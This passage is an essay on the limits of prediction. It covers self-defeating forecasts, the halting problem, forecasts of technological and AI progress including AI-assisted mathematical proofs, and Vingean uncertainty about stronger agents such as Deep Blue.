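The lamp box needs to receive an announced prediction before it can do the opposite. Scriven argued that an intelligent agent can sometimes do the opposite without being told the prediction. He described a "contrapredictive" agent that cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it ends up with. The agent has all the predictor's information and enough time to work through it.

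Suppose this information implies that the agent will choose option *a*. The agent can work this out too, and will then choose something else. So the information either implied something false or implied no choice at all. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help the predictor, because there is no correct forecast to derive. If the predictor learns more and the agent learns the same things, the agent can defeat the new forecast in the same way. Scriven compared this to Gödel's theorem, since adding axioms to a system settles some questions but always leaves others open.

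The agent rarely knows everything the predictor knows. Scriven suggests that it could have observers study its behavior, or fall back on choosing at random, which leaves the predictor with a one in n chance of being right when there are n options. Adding options therefore makes the agent harder to predict. In his Cold War example, Soviet planners choose whether to bomb New York or Los Angeles, and American missile defenses can protect a city 75% of the time if they are all placed there. If the planners choose at random, the defense has a 37.5% chance of success, which falls to 15% if they consider three more cities. Scriven concludes that knowing the range of options matters more in psychology than knowing exact laws.

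The philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966. As Rummens and Cuypers report it, the reply is that either the predictor or the agent can succeed, depending on which calculates faster. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, including any attempt by the agent to reconstruct the prediction, and the agent has to reconstruct the predictor's work. Because each calculation includes the other, they may not both be able to finish before the agent has to choose.

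This is a good objection to Scriven's proof, which simply assumes the agent has enough time. It doesn't affect the lamp box, because the box receives the prediction a minute before noon and only has to reverse it. Rummens and Cuypers add that a predictor who wins on speed may do so only by waiting until the agent has no time left to react, and a prediction made that late is hardly a forecast.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

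Rummens and Cuypers argue that the lamp problem arises because the computer is part of the world it predicts. An observer outside the universe who knew its laws and starting state could correctly predict which button the computer would press and which lamp would light. The observer's forecast would not be an event in the universe, so it wouldn't affect the lamp.

The computer makes its forecast by pressing the button. The laws and the starting state already determine what happens to both the button and the lamp. For the forecast to be correct, the two must also match, and nothing guarantees that they will.

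All human forecasters are inside the world, yet many of their forecasts succeed, because their own influence on what they predict is often negligible. An astronomer's calculations affect Jupiter gravitationally, but far too little to matter. In Cartwright's terms, the forecaster's own activity is one more influence to shield against. Ismael notes that people can ignore this influence when predicting the tides in New Zealand or the winner of an Oscar, but that it is very disruptive in elections and on the stock market, where people act on one another's forecasts.

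Takács thinks that this explanation misses a more basic problem, which arises when the predictor and the agent are the same. Suppose Peter's brain is deterministic, and a computer displays a correct forecast of what he will decide. Reading the forecast changes his brain, so it no longer accounts for everything that will affect his decision. He would need a new forecast that included the effect of reading the first, then another that included the effect of reading the second, and so on.

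But a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If he has good reason to help a neighbor mend a shed, he will probably still help after reading that he is going to. The forecaster has to allow for the forecast's effect on Peter, as the pollster did with voters, and sometimes this is possible. Reading the forecast makes Peter's behavior harder to predict, but a correct forecast is impossible only if he would depart from every forecast he could read.

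### The halting problem

According to Takács, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers argues that a predictor could fail even if it were outside the universe. The argument uses a theorem about the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Dorst compares the proof to the lamp example. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker, which takes the text of any program, together with an input, and reports whether the program will stop. A programmer can then use the checker to build a contrary program, which works as follows:

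1. It takes the text of a program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If the checker reports that it would stop, the contrary program runs forever.
3. If the checker reports that it would run forever, the contrary program stops.

When the contrary program is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker reports that it will stop, and stops if the checker reports that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

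Gijsbers applies the same reasoning to predictors. If an outside predictor follows a procedure that a machine inside the universe could also follow, the machine can use the procedure to predict its own action and then do the opposite. The two don't have to communicate. Stefan Rummens replied in 2024 that this is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents such as people.

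Gijsbers is right that being outside the universe does not by itself protect a predictor, but an outside predictor can succeed when there is a deadline. Suppose it simulates the whole universe step by step until noon. A machine inside the universe cannot finish the same simulation by noon, because it would also have to simulate itself, and Popper's timing argument applies to it. The machine will miss the deadline and do whatever its design dictates in that case, which the outside predictor's simulation will show. An agent can defy a prediction only if it learns the prediction in time, either by being told or by working it out.

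### What theorems about all programs leave open

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general version of Turing's result. Rice's theorem covers any question about what a program computes, rather than how it is written, unless the answer is the same for every program. No program can answer such a question correctly for every program.

No method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "red". For any program X, we can write a new one that first runs X with its printing turned off, then prints "red". The new program prints "red" if and only if X stops. A method that always predicted this correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

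Turing and Rice showed that no single method of prediction works for all programs, but there may still be a method that works for each one. The halting problem therefore doesn't support Takács's conclusion that "no deterministic system C can ever be predicted". For example, anyone can see that a program that counts down from ten and then stops will stop. Programmers who want to be sure that a program will finish can use only loops that run a fixed number of times.

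A time limit also makes the question answerable. We can find out whether a program will stop within a million steps by running it for that long. Even without a time limit, a real computer has finite memory, so without outside input it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. With 100 bits of memory, this takes at most 2^100 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The time needed to compute the answer might therefore make such a machine unpredictable in practice, though Turing's theorem does not.

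### When running the process is the only way to find out

Adding up the numbers from 1 to a million takes 999,999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once. Some processes seem to have no such shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can learn its outcome with substantially less work than going through the steps. Proving that a process is irreducible is usually hard, because the proof must rule out shortcuts that nobody has found yet.

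*Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2024) discusses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which two types of people live on a grid. Each person moves if too many neighbors, say more than 70%, belong to the other type. Although this preference is mild, the grid tends to separate into blocks of a single type. No known formula gives the final map from the starting positions, so researchers have to simulate the moves.

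The philosopher Mark Bedau suggested that a result obtained by simulation might not count as a prediction. Lohse disagrees, because a computer can simulate the moves long before real people make them. Lohse is surely right about forecasting as people practice it, since a correct weather forecast is just as useful when it comes from a simulation. But the simulation has to run faster than the process it predicts. That is easy for a neighborhood changing over several years, but harder for a process that itself runs on a fast computer, because the forecaster then needs a faster computer or a less detailed question.

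Answering a less detailed question is often enough. Someone who has run Schelling's model many times can predict that a new grid will separate into blocks without predicting which type will occupy which corner.

### Which limits apply to predicting someone else

Self-reference, the amount of computation required and missing concepts can each make an agent unpredictable. Self-reference is the problem in the lamp example and in Scriven's proof. It affects forecasts about other people only when they can learn or reconstruct the forecast in time and would act differently because of it. Popper called a forecast's influence on the event it predicts the Oedipus effect. A forecaster can often avoid the problem by keeping the forecast private, or by finding one that will still be true once everyone has read it.

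Computing a prediction takes time, whether the forecaster is predicting someone else, a machine or themselves. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't reduce that time, but a faster computer, a shortcut or a less precise question may.

Missing concepts limit predictions about another person whenever that person may have an idea that is new to the forecaster, as in MacIntyre's wheel example. This limit is a practical one. With unlimited computing power, a forecaster could in principle simulate Haber's laboratory atom by atom and eventually read his notebook in the simulation, but nobody can run such a simulation.

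## How well discoveries and inventions have been forecast

Popper claimed that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. Forecasters have kept trying, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. They have predicted fairly well how fast an existing technology will improve, but have done much worse at predicting when a particular result will arrive. Predictions of what the result will be are harder to score, because someone has to list the possible answers first.

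### How fast a technology gets cheaper

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, Japanese beer and ammonia, though they concede that forecasting innovation "might seem to be an oxymoron". They assumed that each technology's average yearly change in cost over the past few years would continue, and used no information about what engineers were working on.

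They write y for the logarithm of the cost and assume that

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

where μ is the steady yearly change and n_t is a random shock. If μ is −0.1, the cost falls by about 10% a year. The shocks add up, so a bad year leaves the technology more expensive in every later year than it would otherwise have been.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the cost τ years ahead, and K is the typical size of a shock. The τ shocks still to come add τK² to the expected squared error. The forecaster has also had to estimate μ from only m past changes, which leaves an expected squared error of K²/m in the trend. Extending the trend over τ years multiplies that by τ². Measured in units of K², the total is

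(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where the fraction in front allows for having to estimate K from the same few data points.

The table shows the formula's results for a technology with 20 recorded past changes, a cost that falls by about 10% a year, and a K of 0.1, roughly the value Farmer and Lafond found for technologies improving at that rate.

| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of today's cost | Range covered by one typical error either way |
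| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 81% to 101% |
| 10 | 37% | 24% to 55% |
| 20 | 14% | 7% to 26% |

The forecaster can't be sure that the cost will fall next year, but can be fairly confident that it will be lower in ten years, because the decline due to the trend grows in proportion to time, while the typical size of the summed shocks grows only with the square root of time.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, each using only the five preceding changes and looking up to 20 years ahead, and comparing them with what happened. Once they allowed for one year's shock carrying over into the next, the errors for very different technologies and horizons followed nearly the same distribution. They could then estimate the odds for a single case, such as a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Experts have sometimes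 done much worse. For several decades, their forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because it leaves out technologies that a forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive.

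Still, the method partly addresses Popper's complaint that a trend is not a law. Farmer and Lafond estimate how often and how badly trends have failed, and widen the range of their forecast to match. This works as long as future breaks in trends resemble past ones.

But every record in the collection begins after somebody invented the technology. The ammonia series covers 13 years, long after Haber invented his process. Nobody could have used the method in 1898 to forecast the cost of a process that did not yet exist.

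### Scores on AI tests

Forecasters can extrapolate AI systems' scores on standard tests in much the same way. A group of 421 people, most of them fairly junior and with some experience in AI, predicted at the end of 2024 how the best systems would score a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| What they forecast | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
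| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 had already raised the score to 24%. Even so, the forecasters were roughly right about most of the tests. Their largest error was about revenue, which many of them assumed would double or triple, as it had before. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.8 times.

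### Simultaneous discovery

The arrival of a particular result should be easier to forecast if many people are able to find it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an article listing 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection, and the prediction of Neptune by Adams and Le Verrier. They argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the necessary parts and enough able people to combine them.

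Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that simultaneous discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries look solitary only because the rivals stopped work when they heard the news. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases in detail. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51 and four in 17.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that chance would produce much the same pattern, so these numbers don't show that each discovery was bound to come. In his model, 1,000 blindfolded pickers each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree at random. About 184 apples are reached by two pickers, 61 by three and 15 by four, which is close to Merton's count, but about 368 are reached by nobody. If discovery works like this, scientists will miss more than a third of the discoveries within reach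 during any one round. Price chose the size of the tree to fit the data, so the match is only suggestive.

Sometimes a discovery was within reach and hardly anybody took it up. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them only in 1900. So simultaneous discovery gives a forecaster some reason to expect a result, but only a rough idea of when.

The fact that people sometimes make the same discovery independently does not help anyone forecast its content. Anyone who had forecast in 1850 that naturalists would soon explain the origin of species by the survival of favorable variations would have been a co-discoverer with Darwin and Wallace.

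### When a particular result will arrive

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

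One surprise of this kind proves little, since about two in every hundred events with a probability of 2.3% should happen. But the participants also underestimated scores on three other AI tests. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen. The forecasters probably made one large mistake about those improvements, which affected all four answers.

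The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so expecting everything to come sooner would not have fixed their record. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. On the 38 questions that could be settled, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned quantities that change slowly.

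Forecasts about famous mathematical problems have gone wrong in a similar way. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to. The median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% and 20.5%, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% for 2040.

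In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had checked every step with several proof-checking programs by the next day.

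The panel's low numbers may also reflect how long the Clay Institute takes to accept a solution. For this question, a problem counts as solved only when the institute accepts the solution, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, put the chance for 2027 at 2% largely for that reason, though he gave 40% for 2030.

That excuse doesn't apply to the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself. Days before the announcement, the central estimate for its resolution on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). In July, the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many Metaculus users rarely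 update their numbers, so they probably expected a resolution somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near as early as 2026.

Alpöge and Claude finished the proof on November 16, according to Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarizes. For the next four days, anyone outside a small circle who forecast such a proof was forecasting something that had already happened. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner on November 19 where somebody asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. A few people at Anthropic could have given the exact answer because they already knew about the proof.

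Some people did expect the proof early. One reader of Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that somebody would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. But with enough forecasters, somebody will usually be right, and we hear about the winners afterward. All the forecasts taken together are better evidence. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. A crowd with a good general record can therefore still be badly wrong about AI and mathematics.

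Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel on the longest software tasks that AI systems would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The best system stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

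The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, also gives forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which it defines roughly as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, with experts giving a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Nobody can check these dates yet, but the panel's record on nearer questions suggests that the range should be wide, perhaps wider than it is.

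### Guessing the results of studies

Researchers have tested whether people can foresee the content of discoveries by asking them to guess the results of studies they haven't read. The best-known such test is BrainBench, which Luo and colleagues described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They took summaries of recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each, with the same methods but a different result. For example, activity in a brain region might fall in the altered version when it had actually risen. The task was to pick the real summary.

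The 171 neuroscientists who took part got 63.4% right and the language models averaged 81.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers counted the version whose wording was more predictable to each model as its answer, so the models did not explain their choices. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorized the real summaries during training and found none.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, would score better on a set of tests. A model trained on the outcomes of past papers and allowed to search the literature was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, which is close to chance. On unpublished ideas,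 it scored 63.6%. Strong general-purpose models of the time, without the special training, did no better than chance.

These forecasts did predict content, and memory cannot easily explain the success with the last group of ideas. But in both experiments the researchers supplied the two possible answers, and choosing the correct one is much easier than producing it. A study also usually has several findings. If it had five, each with two possible outcomes and independent of the others, a forecaster who is right about each 81.4% of the time would get all five right only 36% of the time. One who is right 63.4% of the time would get all five right 10% of the time.

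A forecast can also be a number, in which case an experimenter doesn't have to narrow the possible answers to two. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line. The model did about as well on unpublished studies. But the experimenters had already chosen what to vary and what to measure.

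### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication, a problem in theoretical computer science, shows how far a forecaster can get when everyone knows the question and can state every possible answer. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.81.

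Researchers then asked how far the exponent could fall, and they call the lowest achievable value ω. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down. By 2024, decades of increasingly elaborate work had brought the exponent of the best known method down to about 2.371. Nobody had proved that ω was higher than 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

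The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. An OpenAI model produced both halves of the proof in the autumn of 2026. On October 2, the company released a method that achieves this exponent. Several mathematicians soon re-proved or extended it, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out the method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24, OpenAI released the proof that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two square matrices with 10,000 rows takes a billion operations at this exponent, compared with a hundred million if the exponent were 2.

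The proof assumes that some method beats 9/4. Applying that method repeatedly could then shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Maier describes how the network would eventually become smaller than the minimum size the model had proved separately, which is a contradiction.

In 2024 anyone in the field could have described every possible answer, since ω had to lie between 2 and 2.371. MacIntyre's argument about the wheel therefore doesn't apply to the number 9/4, and a forecaster could have put odds on it. A forecaster who gave a 50% chance to exactly 2 and spread the rest evenly over the range would have put about 23% on an answer above 2.2. That forecaster would have been surprised in November, but would already have considered the answer possible.

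Extending the trend would have been little use here. From the record of falling exponents, one could infer that somebody would find a better method, but not where the improvements would have to stop. Researchers had other reasons for expecting 2, and they turned out to be mistaken.

For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, mathematicians correctly foresaw the answer but were wrong about the date. Riemann called the hypothesis "very probable" in 1859, in a passage that Aaronson quotes, and most mathematicians came to agree. They did not foresee the argument in either case. Alpöge, who was working on the Riemann proof at the time, wrote that Claude left him "in awe" near the end, and that the argument contained far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need.

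People may fail to notice a discovery even after it has been made. On the way to its result about matrices, OpenAI's model proved that testing whether all the items in a list are different takes a circuit whose size grows faster than the list. Researchers had wanted a result of this type since the 1970s. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), nobody at OpenAI had asked for this proof or noticed it, and two outside mathematicians spotted it after publication.

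### Which parts of Popper's claim the records support

If falling costs count as the growth of knowledge, Farmer and Lafond's results contradict Popper's second step as he worded it, because they used a scientific method that predicted costs fairly well. Popper could reply that a cost isn't a piece of knowledge. The price of solar panels fell through many separate improvements, and the forecast describes none of them. That reply is fair, but it still allows prices to be forecast, and a government planning its electricity supply usually cares more about the price than about how engineers achieved it.

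The poor record on arrival dates isn't evidence for Popper's argument, which allows that a forecaster could know in advance that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis will appear in November 2026. The forecasters on Metaculus missed the date because they underestimated how fast AI was improving and didn't know what a few people at Anthropic knew.

BrainBench and its successors show that some scientific results can be foreseen before the experiment. Neither they nor forecasting tournaments can test the narrower claim that nobody can work out in advance an idea that they don't yet have. Somebody has to write each question beforehand, so all the questions concern discoveries that people could already describe. For example, the proof that ω is 9/4 relies on what the paper calls sphere tensors. The organizers of a 2024 tournament could have asked for the value of ω, but to ask whether the proof would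 use sphere tensors, somebody would first have had to think of them.

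## Vingean uncertainty, or knowing the result without the move

One of Vernor Vinge's first science-fiction stories, "Bookworm, Run!", is about a chimpanzee that scientists have made far more intelligent by linking its brain to a computer. Vinge thought the important story would have been a sequel about the first human with such a mind. He never wrote it, but in a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalls submitting something similar to the magazine editor John Campbell. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

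An author can easily write that a character has solved a problem that defeated everybody else, but if the character has to explain the solution, the author needs to have one. Authors can partly get around this by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, or by starting from a solution they already know and building the problem around it. But they still can't write down an idea that they can't reach in any of these ways.

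Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the same reasoning to prediction. Its *Vinge's Principle* holds that a less capable agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one. The claim applies only to rich domains, which are too complicated for anyone to know perfect play or search all the options.

### The copying argument

Arbital's usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Suppose a club player watches it play. The argument has five steps:

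1. Suppose the club player could always predict Deep Blue's next move, in any position and within the time allowed for a move.
2. She could then play a game of her own by making, in each position, the move she predicts Deep Blue would make there.
3. She would therefore play as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than she does.
5. So she cannot always predict its next move.

The second step assumes that anyone who can predict an action can also perform it. That is true in chess, where moving the pieces takes no skill, but a coach may know what a gymnast will do next and still be unable to do it. The argument therefore applies only where the hard part is deciding what to do. An AI system that outperformed people only because it had faster robots or more money might be entirely predictable.

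The argument shows only that the club player can't predict every move. She may still predict most of them. It also doesn't imply that an equally strong player could do better, since a position may have several good moves and two champions may have no reason to choose the same one.

Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position as the club player. Their program played better than they did, so they could not predict its moves without a machine. They still knew that it would try to win, because they had designed it to search for winning positions. As such a program improves, its makers become more sure that it will win but less sure how it will do so. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

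### RandomBlue

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) noticed that believing someone is skilled may not change your prediction of their next move. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would predict the same move for both, the one that looked best to him. Yet he would confidently bet on Kasparov to win.

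Arbital makes the comparison exact with a hypothetical second program, RandomBlue. Before each move, the club player writes down the probability that Deep Blue would make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue.

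Suppose she knows nothing about chess strategy and gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. Her forecasts are well calibrated, because things she considers 5% likely happen 5% of the time. With these probabilities, RandomBlue picks legal moves at random, and a child could beat it. If she knows more about chess, RandomBlue will play better, but its mistakes will still accumulate over a game. If it makes a losing blunder on only one move in twenty, the chance of at least one such blunder in 40 moves is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

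The two programs differ in why they might make a move that looks bad. When the club player gives Deep Blue a 5% chance of playing a strange move, she mostly means that there is a 5% chance the move is better than it looks. Deep Blue will usually play it only if it calculates that the move is better, whereas RandomBlue will play it one time in twenty regardless.

### Why a surprising move is probably a good one

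After Deep Blue makes a strange move, its opponent should usually think more highly of that move. Suppose the club player is now playing against Deep Blue and considers two of its options. A sound, obvious move would give it a 60% chance of winning. The other option seems to give away a knight. She thinks there is a 95% chance that this is simply a mistake, which would leave Deep Blue with a 20% chance of winning, and a 5% chance that it contains a strong hidden idea, which would give it an 80% chance. Her estimate for the strange move is

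0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%.

She also thinks that Deep Blue would play the strange move 90% of the time if the hidden idea exists and 1% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that she will see it played is therefore

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 5.5%.

When Deep Blue plays it, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 4.5/5.45, or about 83%, that the idea is real. Her estimate for the move rises from 23% to about 70%, higher than the 60% she gave the obvious move. She should now expect the game to go worse for her than she did before.

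The table compares this with what she should conclude if a weaker human player or RandomBlue made the same move. For simplicity, it assumes that all three would follow the move up equally well.

| Who plays the strange move | How often they would play it if it is strong | How often they would play it if it is a mistake | Chance that it is strong, once she has seen it | New estimate of their chance of winning |
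| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue | 90% | 1% | 83% | 70% |
| A weak human player | 20% | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| RandomBlue | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5% | 23% |

The estimate rises whenever a player is more likely to make the move if it is good than if it is bad, and how much it rises depends on how reliable the observer thinks the player is. If she suspected a bug that would make Deep Blue play this move 10% of the time even when it was a mistake, her estimate would rise only to about 39%, and she could reasonably hope that it had blundered.

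People have to judge this reliability from limited evidence. According to Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines* (2023), one of Deep Blue's moves in 1997 seemed so human that Kasparov at first suspected the IBM team of cheating. In 2016 Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, won a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, losing only the fourth game. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published during the match, Yudkowsky wrote that the loss had surprised him. He suggested that programs might spend longer than he had thought at a level where they are partly superhuman but still have flaws that people can learn to exploit. At that level, a program's surprising move may be a mistake.

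### What depends on limited computing power

An observer with unlimited computing power could not give the two programs different chances of winning. By the rules of probability, her forecasts for each move, given all the moves before it, multiply together to give the probability of a complete game:

P(game) = P(first move) × P(second move, given the first) × P(third move, given the first two) × …

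She could work out Deep Blue's chance of winning by adding up the probabilities of all the games in which it wins. RandomBlue chooses its moves with the same probabilities, so the sum would be the same for both programs against the same opponent.

Nobody can carry out this sum, because there are far more possible chess games than atoms in the observable universe. The club player therefore predicts the moves of a mediocre player but, based on Deep Blue's record, the results of a superb one. These forecasts are inconsistent, and she should trust the one based on the record. With unlimited computing power, she would correct her move forecasts by running Deep Blue's program and predicting each move exactly. RandomBlue would then make the same moves as Deep Blue.

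According to Arbital, an observer can predict the result without predicting the move only because she hasn't worked out all the consequences of what she knows. This is true of chess, where both players can see the whole board. Outside chess, the agent may also know facts that the observer doesn't. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives him to the airport through a strange city. He can predict that they will arrive, but not whether the friend will turn left or right at any given junction. He couldn't work out where the streets go by calculation alone. If the route has ten junctions with three options each, a driver who chose at random would have about one chance in 59,000 of following it.

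Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disputed how remarkable this is. One pointed out that people can't calculate a pinball's path but know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the odds on each bounce are enough to predict that the ball will fall, but the odds on each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to predict that he will win. That reply seems right, and it amounts to the RandomBlue test, since a ball that bounced at random with the same odds would still reach the hole.

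A third reader's example was a thermostat set to 20°C. Its owner can predict the temperature of the room for months ahead but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people visit. A heater that switched on just as often on average, but at random, wouldn't keep the room at 20°C. So the thermostat passes the test, although nobody would call it more intelligent than its owner. Knowing the result without the actions is therefore ordinary, and happens whenever a system adjusts its actions to circumstances the observer doesn't know. Deep Blue differs in that it adjusts its moves to facts about the position that its opponent could in principle work out, but not in time.

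### Where perfect play is known

Vinge's Principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses. Anyone who has learned the game can always force at least a draw, so no program can play better. Even so, a program's exact moves may be hard to predict. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with best play, so knowing that a program plays perfectly doesn't reveal where it will start. The copying argument doesn't rule this out, because the observer plays just as well as the program.

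In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta solved checkers, proving by years of computer search that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. But no human can memorize the solution, so for someone without a computer, checkers remains as rich a domain as before, and the principle still applies.

Although chess has never been solved, almost anybody can predict a strong player's move in some positions. If a king is in check with one legal escape, a beginner can name the move. More often, a predictable position has many legal moves, but only one avoids a quick defeat or keeps an advantage. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, call such positions forcing. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested how well several programs predicted human players' moves, and all of them were more accurate when the gap between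 the best and second-best moves was wider.

Games differ in how many forcing positions they contain. Regan and colleagues compared games from tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, in which people used chess programs to help choose their moves, with games that programs of the time played on their own. A grandmaster rated 2500 would be expected to choose the move the analyzing program ranked first about 54.5% of the time in positions from the human-computer games, but only 50% of the time in positions from the program-only games. The human-computer teams had reached crises sooner and left themselves fewer reasonable options. How predictable an agent is therefore depends partly on its situation.

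### Working through the program by hand

As one of Arbital's readers objected, anyone could in principle predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At one position a minute, without sleep, a person would need about 68,000 years to predict a single move.

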